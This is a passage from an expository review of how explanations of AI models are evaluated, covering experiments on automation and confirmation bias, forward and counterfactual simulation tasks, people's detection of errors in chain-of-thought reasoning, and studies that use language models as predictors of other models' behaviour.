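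A companion experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), used a similar task to measure automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff looked at 23 images. The researchers used a real AI system so that participants would react to realistic errors.

People can follow wrong AI suggestions and reject correct ones within the same experiment. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. When their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, participants with experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those without. When their first choice was wrong and the AI was right, the two groups switched 47.1% and 51.0% of the time, so people kept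 a wrong answer about half the time. They may have been biased towards their own view, or reasonably unsure about the AI.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) tries to separate automation bias from confirmation bias in people who diagnosed their own symptoms with help from an AI voice assistant. Participants often dropped their diagnosis when the AI offered another, which suggests automation bias. Their confidence also rose more when the AI agreed with them than it fell when the AI disagreed, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias. They limit the claim to the sample as a whole because they didn't separate people who generally trust AI from people who don't.

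The difference in confidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person with no bias could show it too. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the person is 60% sure of theirs, and they know that the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI agrees, Bayes' rule gives

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%

If the AI disagrees, the person should switch and be 73% sure of the new diagnosis. Their confidence in the final diagnosis rises whether or not the AI agrees, but it rises more when the AI agrees. To show a bias, a researcher would have to compare people's confidence with the confidence that the AI's accuracy justified.

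Explanations can also change what people believe about the subject of a model's predictions. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this in two experiments, one with laypeople playing an abstract investment game and one with property professionals estimating the listing prices of real German apartments. Some participants decided alone, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw a prediction with an explanation.

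A working-paper version of *Expl(AI)ned* describes how people responded to explanations from LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple one and reports how much each feature counted. People changed the weight they gave to each piece of information to match the explanations. But their beliefs about which information was relevant changed unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. For example, an estate agent who thinks balconies raise prices might treat an explanation that agrees as proof, but dismiss one that gives balconies no weight. The agent could then become more certain of a mistaken belief and apply it to the next apartment.

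### A model that answers unexpectedly

González and colleagues asked people to predict a model's answers (forward simulation). This is much easier when the model answers as a person would, because someone who ignores the explanation and just answers the question will often match an accurate model. The researchers therefore added a model whose answers made little sense.

Both models were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, and both answered questions about short Wikipedia passages by selecting words from the passage. The good model had learned to answer correctly, while the odd model had learned to find the last word of the question and select its first occurrence in the passage. For the question "When was the Latin version of the word Norman first recorded?", the odd model looks for "recorded", whereas a person looks for a date.

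The researchers also used passages with added distractor sentences, which tend to mislead reading models but not people. Each model's score, from 0 to 1, measures how much its answers overlap with the correct ones. Distractors lowered the good model's score from 0.79 to 0.66. The odd model scored 0.17 on ordinary passages and 0.15 with distractors.

On Mechanical Turk, 123 people each worked through 35 questions. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the ten words that scored highest under one of two feature attribution methods. The first, plain gradients, measures how a tiny change to each word's numerical representation would affect the output. The second, integrated gradients, adds up these measurements along a path from a blank input to the real one. For each question, participants marked the words they thought the model had selected and then saw its actual answer.

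For each condition, the table gives the percentage of people's predictions that matched the model's answer, then the percentage that matched the true answer. It leaves out each person's first 15 questions, which the researchers treated as training.

| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary | 45 / 46 | 84 / 88 | 79 / 81 |
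| Good model, distractors | 38 / 48 | 52 / 35 | 49 / 60 |
| Odd model, ordinary | 16 / 48 | 58 / 22 | 69 / 6 |
| Odd model, distractors | 12 / 34 | 63 / 18 | 72 / 15 |

Without highlights, people predicting the odd model's answers on ordinary passages chose the true answer three times as often as the model's answer, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. With highlights from plain gradients, they chose the model's answer 69% of the time and the true answer 6% of the time. The highlights evidently helped people set aside their own answer and predict the model's.

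Which of the two methods did better also depended on the model. Integrated gradients beat the other method for the good model (84% vs. 79%) but did worse for the odd one (58% vs. 69%), so a researcher who had tested only the good model would have recommended integrated gradients.

However, the reversal depends on dropping the first 15 questions. González and colleagues chose that cut-off after seeing that people who had highlights became more accurate around then. With all 35 questions included, plain gradients did better than integrated gradients in every condition, by 82% to 71% for the good model on ordinary passages and by 64% to 34% for the odd one. The researchers suggest that people needed longer to learn how to use integrated gradients. That is plausible, but the reversal would then apply only to practised participants, and another experiment should check it with a cut-off fixed in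 advance. The evidence that highlights were better than no highlights with the odd model is much stronger, since the advantage appears in both analyses.

The researchers controlled which model and highlights each group saw, so the experiment can support causal conclusions about both if the groups were otherwise similar. They recruited separate groups but don't describe assigning people at random. The odd model agreed less with people's expectations, but it was also simpler, following one rule and always selecting a single word. Its simplicity may have affected the ranking of the two methods as much as its strangeness did.

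In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they expected to perform better. When choosing between the good model and the odd one, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that was not significant. The researchers then replaced the odd model with a smaller version of BERT that made more mistakes than the good model but still answered sensibly. Accuracy with plain gradients was 85%, but with integrated gradients it fell to 52%, about the same as guessing.

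Participants' comments help explain the drop. In the harder comparison, participants complained of irrelevant words in about half of their comments on integrated gradients, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. People seem to have picked the model whose highlights looked sensible, which doesn't work when a good model's highlights look strange. If integrated gradients were the more faithful method, which González and colleagues leave open, people did worse with the more accurate explanation.

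### Believing wrong predictions

People in experiments with images were similarly ready to accept what an explanation seemed to support. For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, using image classifiers and four explanation methods. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the image to small patches from training images, so an explanation might compare a bird's wing with a wing in a training image.

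In one task, participants saw a photograph with a prediction and its explanation, then judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 60% of the wrong predictions on average across methods and image sets. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, they accepted 72.4% of correct predictions and 67.2% of wrong ones, so the heatmaps barely helped them tell the two apart. ProtoPNet helped more, as participants accepted 73.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones.

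Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the label doesn't fit well because participants had little prior opinion to confirm. Most people can't tell similar bird species apart, and the researchers hid the names of the predicted species to stop participants from relying on what they knew. Participants may have assumed that a computer is usually right, or may just have tended to answer "correct".

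Kim and colleagues also had no comparison group without explanations. They reasoned that a prediction with no name and no explanation would give people nothing to judge. This is a sensible reason, but without that group we can't tell from the 60% how much the explanations increased people's belief.

The second task made it harder to agree with the classifier by default. Participants saw four predictions with their explanations and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the classifier's own prediction was right, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds chose correctly 71.2% of the time. When the classifier was wrong, this fell to 26.4%, close to chance, so people got little help in the cases where they most needed it. Kim and colleagues suggest that explanations of right answers may look more coherent.

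Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, looked for a related effect in explanations of answers to questions about short texts. They first asked 40 people to highlight words or write explanations, then showed another 136 people explanations from humans or machines. This second group found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones. Pafla and colleagues suggest that participants compared the highlights with the words they thought were relevant, and warn of "explanation confirmation bias".

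Participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with the explanations tended to perform better. The design made this correlation likely, because the researchers had arranged for half of the AI's answers to be wrong. Integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw them had the highest average score. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, so this doesn't show that unpopular explanations help.

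### Doctors, students and butterflies

If prior beliefs affect how people judge explanations, experts may be especially vulnerable because they have more of them. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students.

Doctors and students worked on three tasks. The doctors were the experts on the first, which used chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The second used male and female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught only the students how to tell the sexes apart, so the students were the experts and the doctors were laypeople. For the third, both groups learned to distinguish monarchs from viceroys, a similar-looking species.

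Han and colleagues invented the models, drew their highlights in Adobe Illustrator and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. Each highlight marked either the relevant part of the image, such as the diseased area of a lung, or an irrelevant part. A number between 0 and 1 beside it gave the explanation's fidelity, which was either extremely high or extremely low. Participants, who had learned how to read this number, saw all four combinations of highlight and fidelity in each task, supposedly from different models. They recommended or rejected each model on a scale from −2 to 2.

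Experts gave scores 0.95 to 1.81 points higher when the highlight marked the relevant area, and the increase was statistically significant in every comparison. This was reasonable when the fidelity number was high, since an accurate explanation that points to the diseased lung is a good sign. But a sensible-looking highlight still raised experts' scores by 0.95 to 1.47 points when the number indicated that it didn't describe the model. The highlight's position was then no evidence about the model, so this increase is the clearest sign of bias in the experiment. One doctor said that the heatmap mattered more than "any F value stats".

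Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on fidelity, but the evidence is thin. Higher fidelity raised laypeople's scores significantly in only one of four comparisons, the one in which doctors looked at butterflies with irrelevant highlights. Among students looking at X-rays, the increases were 0.32 and 0.09 points, small enough to be due to chance. The paper gives 0.0001 as its significance threshold after correcting for 36 tests, but 0.05 divided by 36 is 0.0014, and the paper uses 0.0014 to mark its results.

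Because each participant saw every combination, the effect of the highlights on experts' recommendations is causal. The comparison between experts and laypeople is less certain because people weren't randomly assigned to study medicine, and the researchers taught the butterfly distinction to the students as a group. Still, relevant highlights affected both doctors with years of training and students who had just learned about butterflies, so the effect isn't limited to doctors. Real users would have even less help than these participants, since they rarely get a reliable fidelity number with an explanation.

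### Flawed reasoning with an agreeable verdict

Most of these experiments used highlights, but people now often see a model's reasoning written out step by step, known as a chain of thought. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in such text. They used GPT-4V, a model that reads images and text, to write reasoning about 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture. For every scenario they prepared one version whose verdict matched the label in an existing dataset and one with the opposite verdict.

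The researchers checked that the reasoning chains were sound, then left some unchanged and edited the rest. They removed a necessary step (omission), reversed an earlier claim (contradiction), or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text (hallucination). Each of 800 participants saw one chain and its verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then how much they agreed with the verdict, and then how much they would trust the system.

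The table shows the percentage who reported an error:

| Reasoning | Overall | Verdict matches the label | Verdict contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 4 | 27 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 55 | 82 |
| Hallucination | 66.3 | 51 | 78 |

People reported an error in 39.4% of chains with an omission and 15.5% of chains with no error. They were much better at noticing contradictions and hallucinations, which are visible in the text. Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have filled in some missing steps because those steps seemed too obvious to mention. Each kind of error appeared in a different set of scenarios, so comparing their detection rates is valid only if the sets were about equally difficult.

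The last two columns come closest to a test of belief bias. People were nearly seven times as likely to report an error in clean reasoning when the verdict contradicted the label. This effect is causal because the researchers chose the verdict and assigned participants at random.

The verdict seems mainly to have changed how willing people were to report an error, with little consistent effect on how well they told flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. When the verdict went against their own view, people were more likely to report an error in both sound and flawed reasoning. For contradictions, the gap between correct reports and false alarms was 51 percentage points when the verdict matched their view and 55 when it opposed it. For omissions, the gap was 27 points with a matching verdict and 21 with an opposing one.

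Some of this willingness may have been reasonable. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, as in the example about flying birds. A participant who was sure that the verdict was wrong therefore had reason to suspect a factual error, even without finding one.

Participants who agreed more also reported more trust (*r* = 0.82) and fewer errors (*r* = −0.29). Among those who saw flawed reasoning, people who noticed the error gave an average agreement of 3.30 out of 7. Those who missed it averaged 4.08, close to the 4.21 for reasoning without errors. These links are correlations, so agreement may have made people less careful, or noticing an error may have made them agree less. Park and colleagues say their findings don't show that agreement reduces attention.

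The order of the questions matters here too. Park and colleagues treat the answers about errors as a sign of spontaneous scrutiny, but a question about errors prompts people to look for them. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home isn't asked about errors and might notice fewer than 39% of omissions. Participants who had just reported an error may also have felt they ought to disagree with the verdict.

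The researchers also randomly assigned the tone of the reasoning. When it used words such as "clearly" and "definitely", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% when the wording was neutral. Agreement and reported trust hardly changed. Confident wording therefore made people less likely to report errors, an effect that a trust questionnaire would have missed.

None of this tests fidelity, because the researchers knew whether the text contained an error but not whether GPT-4V had reached its verdict by the steps it wrote. Readers who overlook a missing step in the argument are unlikely to notice when the explanation omits a cause of the verdict, since that omission may leave no gap in the argument.

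### Controls for prior belief

González and colleagues added a model that behaves unexpectedly, which stops people from succeeding just by giving their own answer. But nobody would deploy a system that looks for the last word of the question, and the best explanation for that system may not be the best for one that people use. Their smaller version of BERT is a more realistic control, since developers do have to choose between two models that both give sensible answers. However, its answers still often match what people expect, so it removes less of the influence of prior belief.

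Adding distractor sentences to the input leaves the ordinary model unchanged. This is closer to real use, although few people will encounter text written to mislead a reading model. Distractors are also a weak control when they rarely mislead the model. The good model's score fell by only 0.13, so on many passages a participant could still predict its answer by finding the correct one.

Invented domains remove prior knowledge more completely. The experiments by Narayanan and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues concern what aliens like to eat, a subject on which nobody has firm opinions. For question-answering models, González and colleagues suggest writing passages about fictitious facts. But a doctor would draw on medical knowledge when using an explanation, and an experiment that removes this knowledge can't show how it affects the result. Unfamiliar birds are a compromise because the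 photographs and classifiers are real, though Kim and colleagues note that an ideal evaluation would use bird experts working on a real application.

Hiding the verdict stops people from judging the explanation by whether they like the answer. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes, and researchers could repeat Park and colleagues' experiment but ask about errors before revealing the verdict. But people outside an experiment nearly always see the output, because that is what they want explained. A heatmap can be hard to interpret if people don't know whether it is meant to support "dog" or "cat", and a chain of thought usually reveals its conclusion before the end.

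Researchers can also give participants a belief, as Han and colleagues did with their butterfly lesson. If researchers taught a randomly chosen half of the participants, any difference between the halves would come from the lesson and not from who chose to study what. But the knowledge would be only a few minutes old, and people may give it up more easily than something they have relied on for years.

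## Prediction tasks: can people say what the model will do?

In a prediction task, participants might predict whether a classifier will call a film review positive or negative. Researchers can check the predictions by running the classifier on the review, even if nobody knows why it gives the output it does. If a participant predicts "negative" and the classifier outputs "positive", the participant was wrong, however convincing the explanation seemed.

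Marking predictions is more objective than asking people to rate explanations, but the researcher still chooses which inputs to ask about, what participants see beforehand and which score to compare theirs with. A bad choice can make a useless explanation look helpful or a good one look useless.

### How the tasks work

A typical forward simulation study goes like this:

1. In training, participants read an input and guess the model's output. They then see the actual output and an explanation of it.
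2. In the test, they predict the outputs for new inputs, with no explanations and no feedback.
3. A control group does the same training and test without ever seeing an explanation.
4. The researcher runs the model on the test inputs, marks the predictions and subtracts the control group's accuracy from that of the group with explanations.

The control group is needed because people can learn a lot from feedback alone. After enough reviews, someone might notice without any highlights that the name classifier tends to label reviews mentioning Spielberg as positive. The subtraction in the last step shows what the explanations added. A participant who had repeatedly seen "Spielberg" highlighted might predict "positive" for a review that begins "Spielberg's dullest film in years", while most of the control group would probably predict "negative".

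In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the input. For the Spielberg review, the edit could delete the director's name. The praise classifier would still give a probability of 93%, but the name classifier's sum would fall to zero and its probability to 50%. A participant shown the true highlight could work out which would happen, while the false highlight would lead them to the wrong answer.

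### Faults in the design

The explanation may reveal the model's output. Someone who reads "The reviewer enjoyed the film and ranks it near a masterpiece" will predict "positive", even if the classifier looked only at the director's name. The explanation "The output is positive" would get a perfect score on such a test. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call for researchers to explain one set of inputs and test people on another. They list three earlier studies that used the same inputs for both. Revealing the output may also have inflated the gains in the experiment by González and colleagues, whose participants saw highlights for the same question they were answering.

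When a model is usually right, people can also predict its output well by just giving the correct answer. This problem led González and colleagues to add their odd model. If a classifier and a participant each label 90% of reviews correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of reviews, although the participant knows nothing about the classifier. Hase and Bansal chose their test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. The same participant would agree with the classifier on only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of such inputs.

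Counterfactual tasks have a similar problem, because a small edit often leaves the output unchanged and people can just repeat the original output. Hase and Bansal therefore made edits equally likely to change the output or leave it unchanged. Their film review model was right 81% of the time, but balancing made its errors far more common in the test than they would be in use.

Withholding explanations during the test prevents leakage but makes the task very hard. Hase and Bansal showed people 16 training examples, which they couldn't look at again while making predictions. One explanation method listed five words per review, so participants had to remember up to 80 words and their weights, then predict the model's output for new reviews that might contain few of those words. Some participants said they struggled to retain what they had learned. If explanations don't improve accuracy on such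 a test, they may be unfaithful, or people may have understood them and then forgotten them.

Letting participants skip inputs also distorts the results. The rule "reviews containing 'masterpiece' are positive" might help people predict the model's output perfectly for the few reviews with that word, but not for the rest. If people answer only when the rule applies, a very narrow explanation gets a very high score. Hase and Bansal made their participants predict every output.

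### Five methods on two kinds of data

Hase and Bansal used these precautions to test five explanation methods on two small neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a row of facts about each person (tabular data) to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

LIME gives weights to words or facts in the input. Anchor finds a rule that nearly guarantees the same output whenever it applies. The prototype method shows a similar case that the model has learned to use for comparison. The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. A composite explanation combines all four.

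The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The researchers tested everyone on the same inputs before and after they saw explanations, rather than using a separate control group. Average accuracy beforehand was 62.7% on the reviews and 70.7% on the tabular data. The table shows the change in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval. The first two columns of results combine both tasks, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

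| Method | Reviews | Tabular data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

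Of the twenty changes, only those for LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual task (p = 0.032) were statistically significant. If no method worked, about one in twenty comparisons would still be significant by chance, so even these two results need replication. The intervals are also wide. Some combinations of method and data had only three or four completed tests, and the results for reviews are compatible with both no gain and a gain of ten points.

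Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but their participants also saw the training examples and the test inputs a second time. A group that repeated the same steps without explanations would have shown how much people improved through practice.

One of their examples shows that a true explanation can fail to help people predict the model's output. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and an edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Anchor's rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" are positive, which didn't cover the edited version. LIME gave tiny weights to the words that changed. After people had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 predictions were right. The edited sentence is also barely English, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that no real review would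 read like this.

The participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether participants got the counterfactual question right. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Composite explanations were among the best rated on both kinds of data, although they raised accuracy on the tabular data by only 0.3 points.

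### Hard to use, or wrong about the model?

When someone's prediction is wrong, the explanation may have been false, or the person may have failed to work out what it implied. In the 2019 experiments by Lage and colleagues, the explanations couldn't be false because the researchers, like Narayanan and colleagues, had written the rules themselves.

Besides aliens' food preferences, the researchers invented a clinical domain, in which a system recommended medicines for aliens' symptoms, to test whether a decision that felt riskier would change the results. Every question involved a different alien, so people couldn't carry over what they had learned from the last one. The made-up drug names began with the same letter as their class ("Aerove" was an antibiotic) to make them about as easy to handle as food names.

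Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms repeated. They recorded response time and accuracy. Before learning whether their answer was right, participants also rated how easy the explanation was to use. New concepts again affected performance more than repeated terms did, this time across both domains and all the tasks. Response time is useful because two explanations can lead to equally accurate answers even if one takes twice as long to use. Information transfer rate combines speed and accuracy in a single number.

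Even a completely faithful explanation, such as a list of all a neural network's weights, can fail a prediction test because it is too complicated. In a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people could predict the output of a simple linear model of property prices when it used two facts about each property but not when it used eight.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tried to make the task easier. They gave people a test question after every two training examples, so there was less to remember. They also chose to use the task of judging whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, a subject on which people have few useful opinions. People get this right about 60% of the time, compared with 88% for the study's logistic regression and 90% for its version of BERT.

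No explanation clearly improved people's predictions in the test phase. For the logistic regression, accuracy was 53.1% in the control group and 54.5% among people who had seen the model's word weights during training. Those weights determine the model's output, so the lack of clear improvement can't be due to unfaithful explanations. The task was probably still too hard, since each output depends on many words and people had seen only twenty training reviews.

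The researchers had anticipated this and added an editing task. After guessing the output, participants rewrote the review to make the model less confident, without changing what it conveyed about the hotel. This task detected a benefit that the prediction task had missed. In the test phase, people who had trained with the weights reduced the logistic regression's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 in the control group. A person who knows that a model associates "my husband" with fake reviews can use that to edit a review even if they can't add up the weights of all the other words.

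### Predicting from a written explanation

A written explanation often implies something about inputs other than the one it explains. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used this to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly wasn't hard to find.

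Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a score called simulation precision. For each answer and explanation, language models wrote ten related yes-or-no questions. People recruited through Mechanical Turk then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. The researchers discarded the questions for which it implied nothing and ran the model on the rest:

precision = number of questions where the reader's inference matches the model's answer / number of questions where the reader can infer an answer

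Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would infer that the model will also say sparrows, penguins and ostriches can fly, but could infer nothing about its answer for bats. If the model then says that sparrows can fly but penguins and ostriches can't, the explanation's precision is 1/3, because one of the reader's three inferences was correct.

Chen and colleagues left out questions about which the explanation implied nothing. This could favour narrow explanations, so they also measured generality, meaning how varied the remaining questions were. Generality and precision were almost unrelated.

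On general-knowledge questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before answering or justified its answer afterwards. Explanations from GPT-4, the best model of 2023, still led readers to the wrong prediction on roughly one question in six.

Precision had almost no relationship with plausibility. Chen and colleagues had people rate four explanations per question for factual correctness and logical coherence, then checked whether the better-rated ones were more precise. The average correlation was 0.012, where 1 would be a perfect match. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so the ratings were not pure noise.

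However, precision was also noisy. About six of the ten questions usually remained, so one unexpected answer could change an explanation's precision by 17 percentage points. Random variation this large pushes a correlation towards zero. The result is good evidence against a strong link between plausibility and precision, but the study could have missed a modest one.

A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so someone who ignored the explanation and knew the right answers might have done nearly as well. In one check, they forced models to justify the answer the models had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They took this as evidence that the score can detect bad explanations. But they used only questions that the model had answered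 correctly, so the forced explanations all defended wrong answers. A reader who believed them would predict more wrong answers from a model that was usually right. Precision could therefore have fallen as much because the explanations supported false answers as because they misdescribed the model.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing comparison by having 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but it is small enough to be due to chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

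Accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers made the follow-up questions. Before people saw explanations, they were right 82% of the time when the question changed only a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", because they could usually assume the answer would stay the same. When the question reversed an assumption of the original question, they were right 36% of the time. Some people switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading a persuasive detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and took it to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

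Results may differ for other tasks and newer models. In a 2026 study of classification decisions about tabular data, Mayne and colleagues reported that language models' explanations of their own answers did help predict the models' behaviour.

### Models in place of participants

Predictions are easy to mark, but recruiting people to make thousands of them is expensive, so researchers have started to use other models as the predictors. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to answer the questions a participant would get. It reports that the program did better with explanations that helped people than with explanations that didn't, using Hase and Bansal's forward simulation results as one of the comparisons. Newer studies usually give the task to a general-purpose language model without training it for the task.

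The largest recent example has no human participants at all. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, introduced CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to find out what affects it. They published it in August 2026. The answer key comes from rerunning the model, in these steps:

1. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
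2. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. An agent (a language model that can run experiments) edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses and counts how many show the behaviour.
4. The researchers turn the edit into a claim that it would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard anything in between.

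In one case, Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, was given a short piece of code that multiplied a random number by a parameter called "max" and then added one called "min". Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit of the result in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The error rate fell by 83 percentage points, so the claim that renaming the parameters would matter is true.

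A predictor then read the original conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also use an interpretability tool that reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled components.

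The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
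| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model and when they varied how much the predictors could use the tools.

The tools' output did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims.

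In another case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

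### Do these results apply to people?

The best evidence that models can replace participants comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.486, and people's agreement with each other was 0.504. But they were judging what an explanation implies, which mostly takes reading comprehension. The result doesn't show that an explanation would improve a person's predictions as much as a model's.

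Hong and Roth's results suggest that it might not. Explanations raised a stronger model's accuracy by about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 30, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people also answered, the model matched their predictions only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would match 50% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models could decline to predict and the participants had to guess. On one set of questions, the weaker model scored 40.5% without explanations, which is worse than chance, probably because it often declined. Some of its gain may have come from answering more often.

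An explanation can appear to help or harm depending on which model uses it to make predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models. The weaker models' predictions improved, but the stronger models' predictions got worse because they relied on specific claims that were often false. Human participants could resemble either group.

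The CHIVE result counts against the claim that the three tools provide easily usable evidence about why a model behaved as it did, since three capable predictors failed to benefit. The tools could still be useful to people. A person might predict less accurately from the conversation alone and so have more to gain, but might also find it harder than a model to sort through dozens of descriptions of activations. Researchers could use models to screen explanation methods cheaply and then test the promising ones on people, but they would need to check occasionally that the rejected methods don't help people either.

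### What a correct prediction proves

Explanations must contain usable information about the model's outputs if they reliably improve people's predictions on inputs they didn't cover, and a control group rules out practice and guessing as the cause. A good rating can't establish this. But the explanations can still be wrong about how the model works.

Arora and colleagues found that the standard explanations of BERT's outputs, from LIME and integrated gradients, didn't help people lower BERT's confidence. The researchers then trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT and showed people that model's word weights, which did help them manipulate BERT. The weights were a useful guide to BERT's behaviour even though they described its mechanism poorly, since a linear model adds up fixed word weights while BERT processes each word in the context of the others.

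The same thing could happen with the film classifiers. If reviewers usually praise Spielberg, someone who wrongly believes that the name classifier responds to praise might predict its output correctly for 90% of the reviews that mention him. They would be wrong only on the other 10%, which name him without praising him. A false explanation could therefore score highly in a test on ordinary reviews, but it would score near zero in a test that used only hostile reviews of Spielberg.

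Chen and colleagues treat this kind of test as a special case of faithfulness evaluation, with a person as the predictor. Hong and Roth are more cautious and say that an explanation can improve predictions without faithfully describing how the model decides. Their caution seems right, because outputs alone can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave identically on every test input.

A wrong prediction also doesn't prove that an explanation was unfaithful. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model whose explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores would expect it to answer that pigs can use chopsticks. If it answers that they can't, it may have applied its rule consistently but lacked the fact that pigs are omnivores.

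Researchers can make a prediction test more demanding by using inputs for which rival explanations imply different outputs, such as the Spielberg review with his name deleted. This works well when they can list the rival explanations, but they rarely can for a large language model. An explanation that passes the test may therefore still be wrong in a way that nobody thought to check.

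## Information transfer rate: scoring people and models in bits per second

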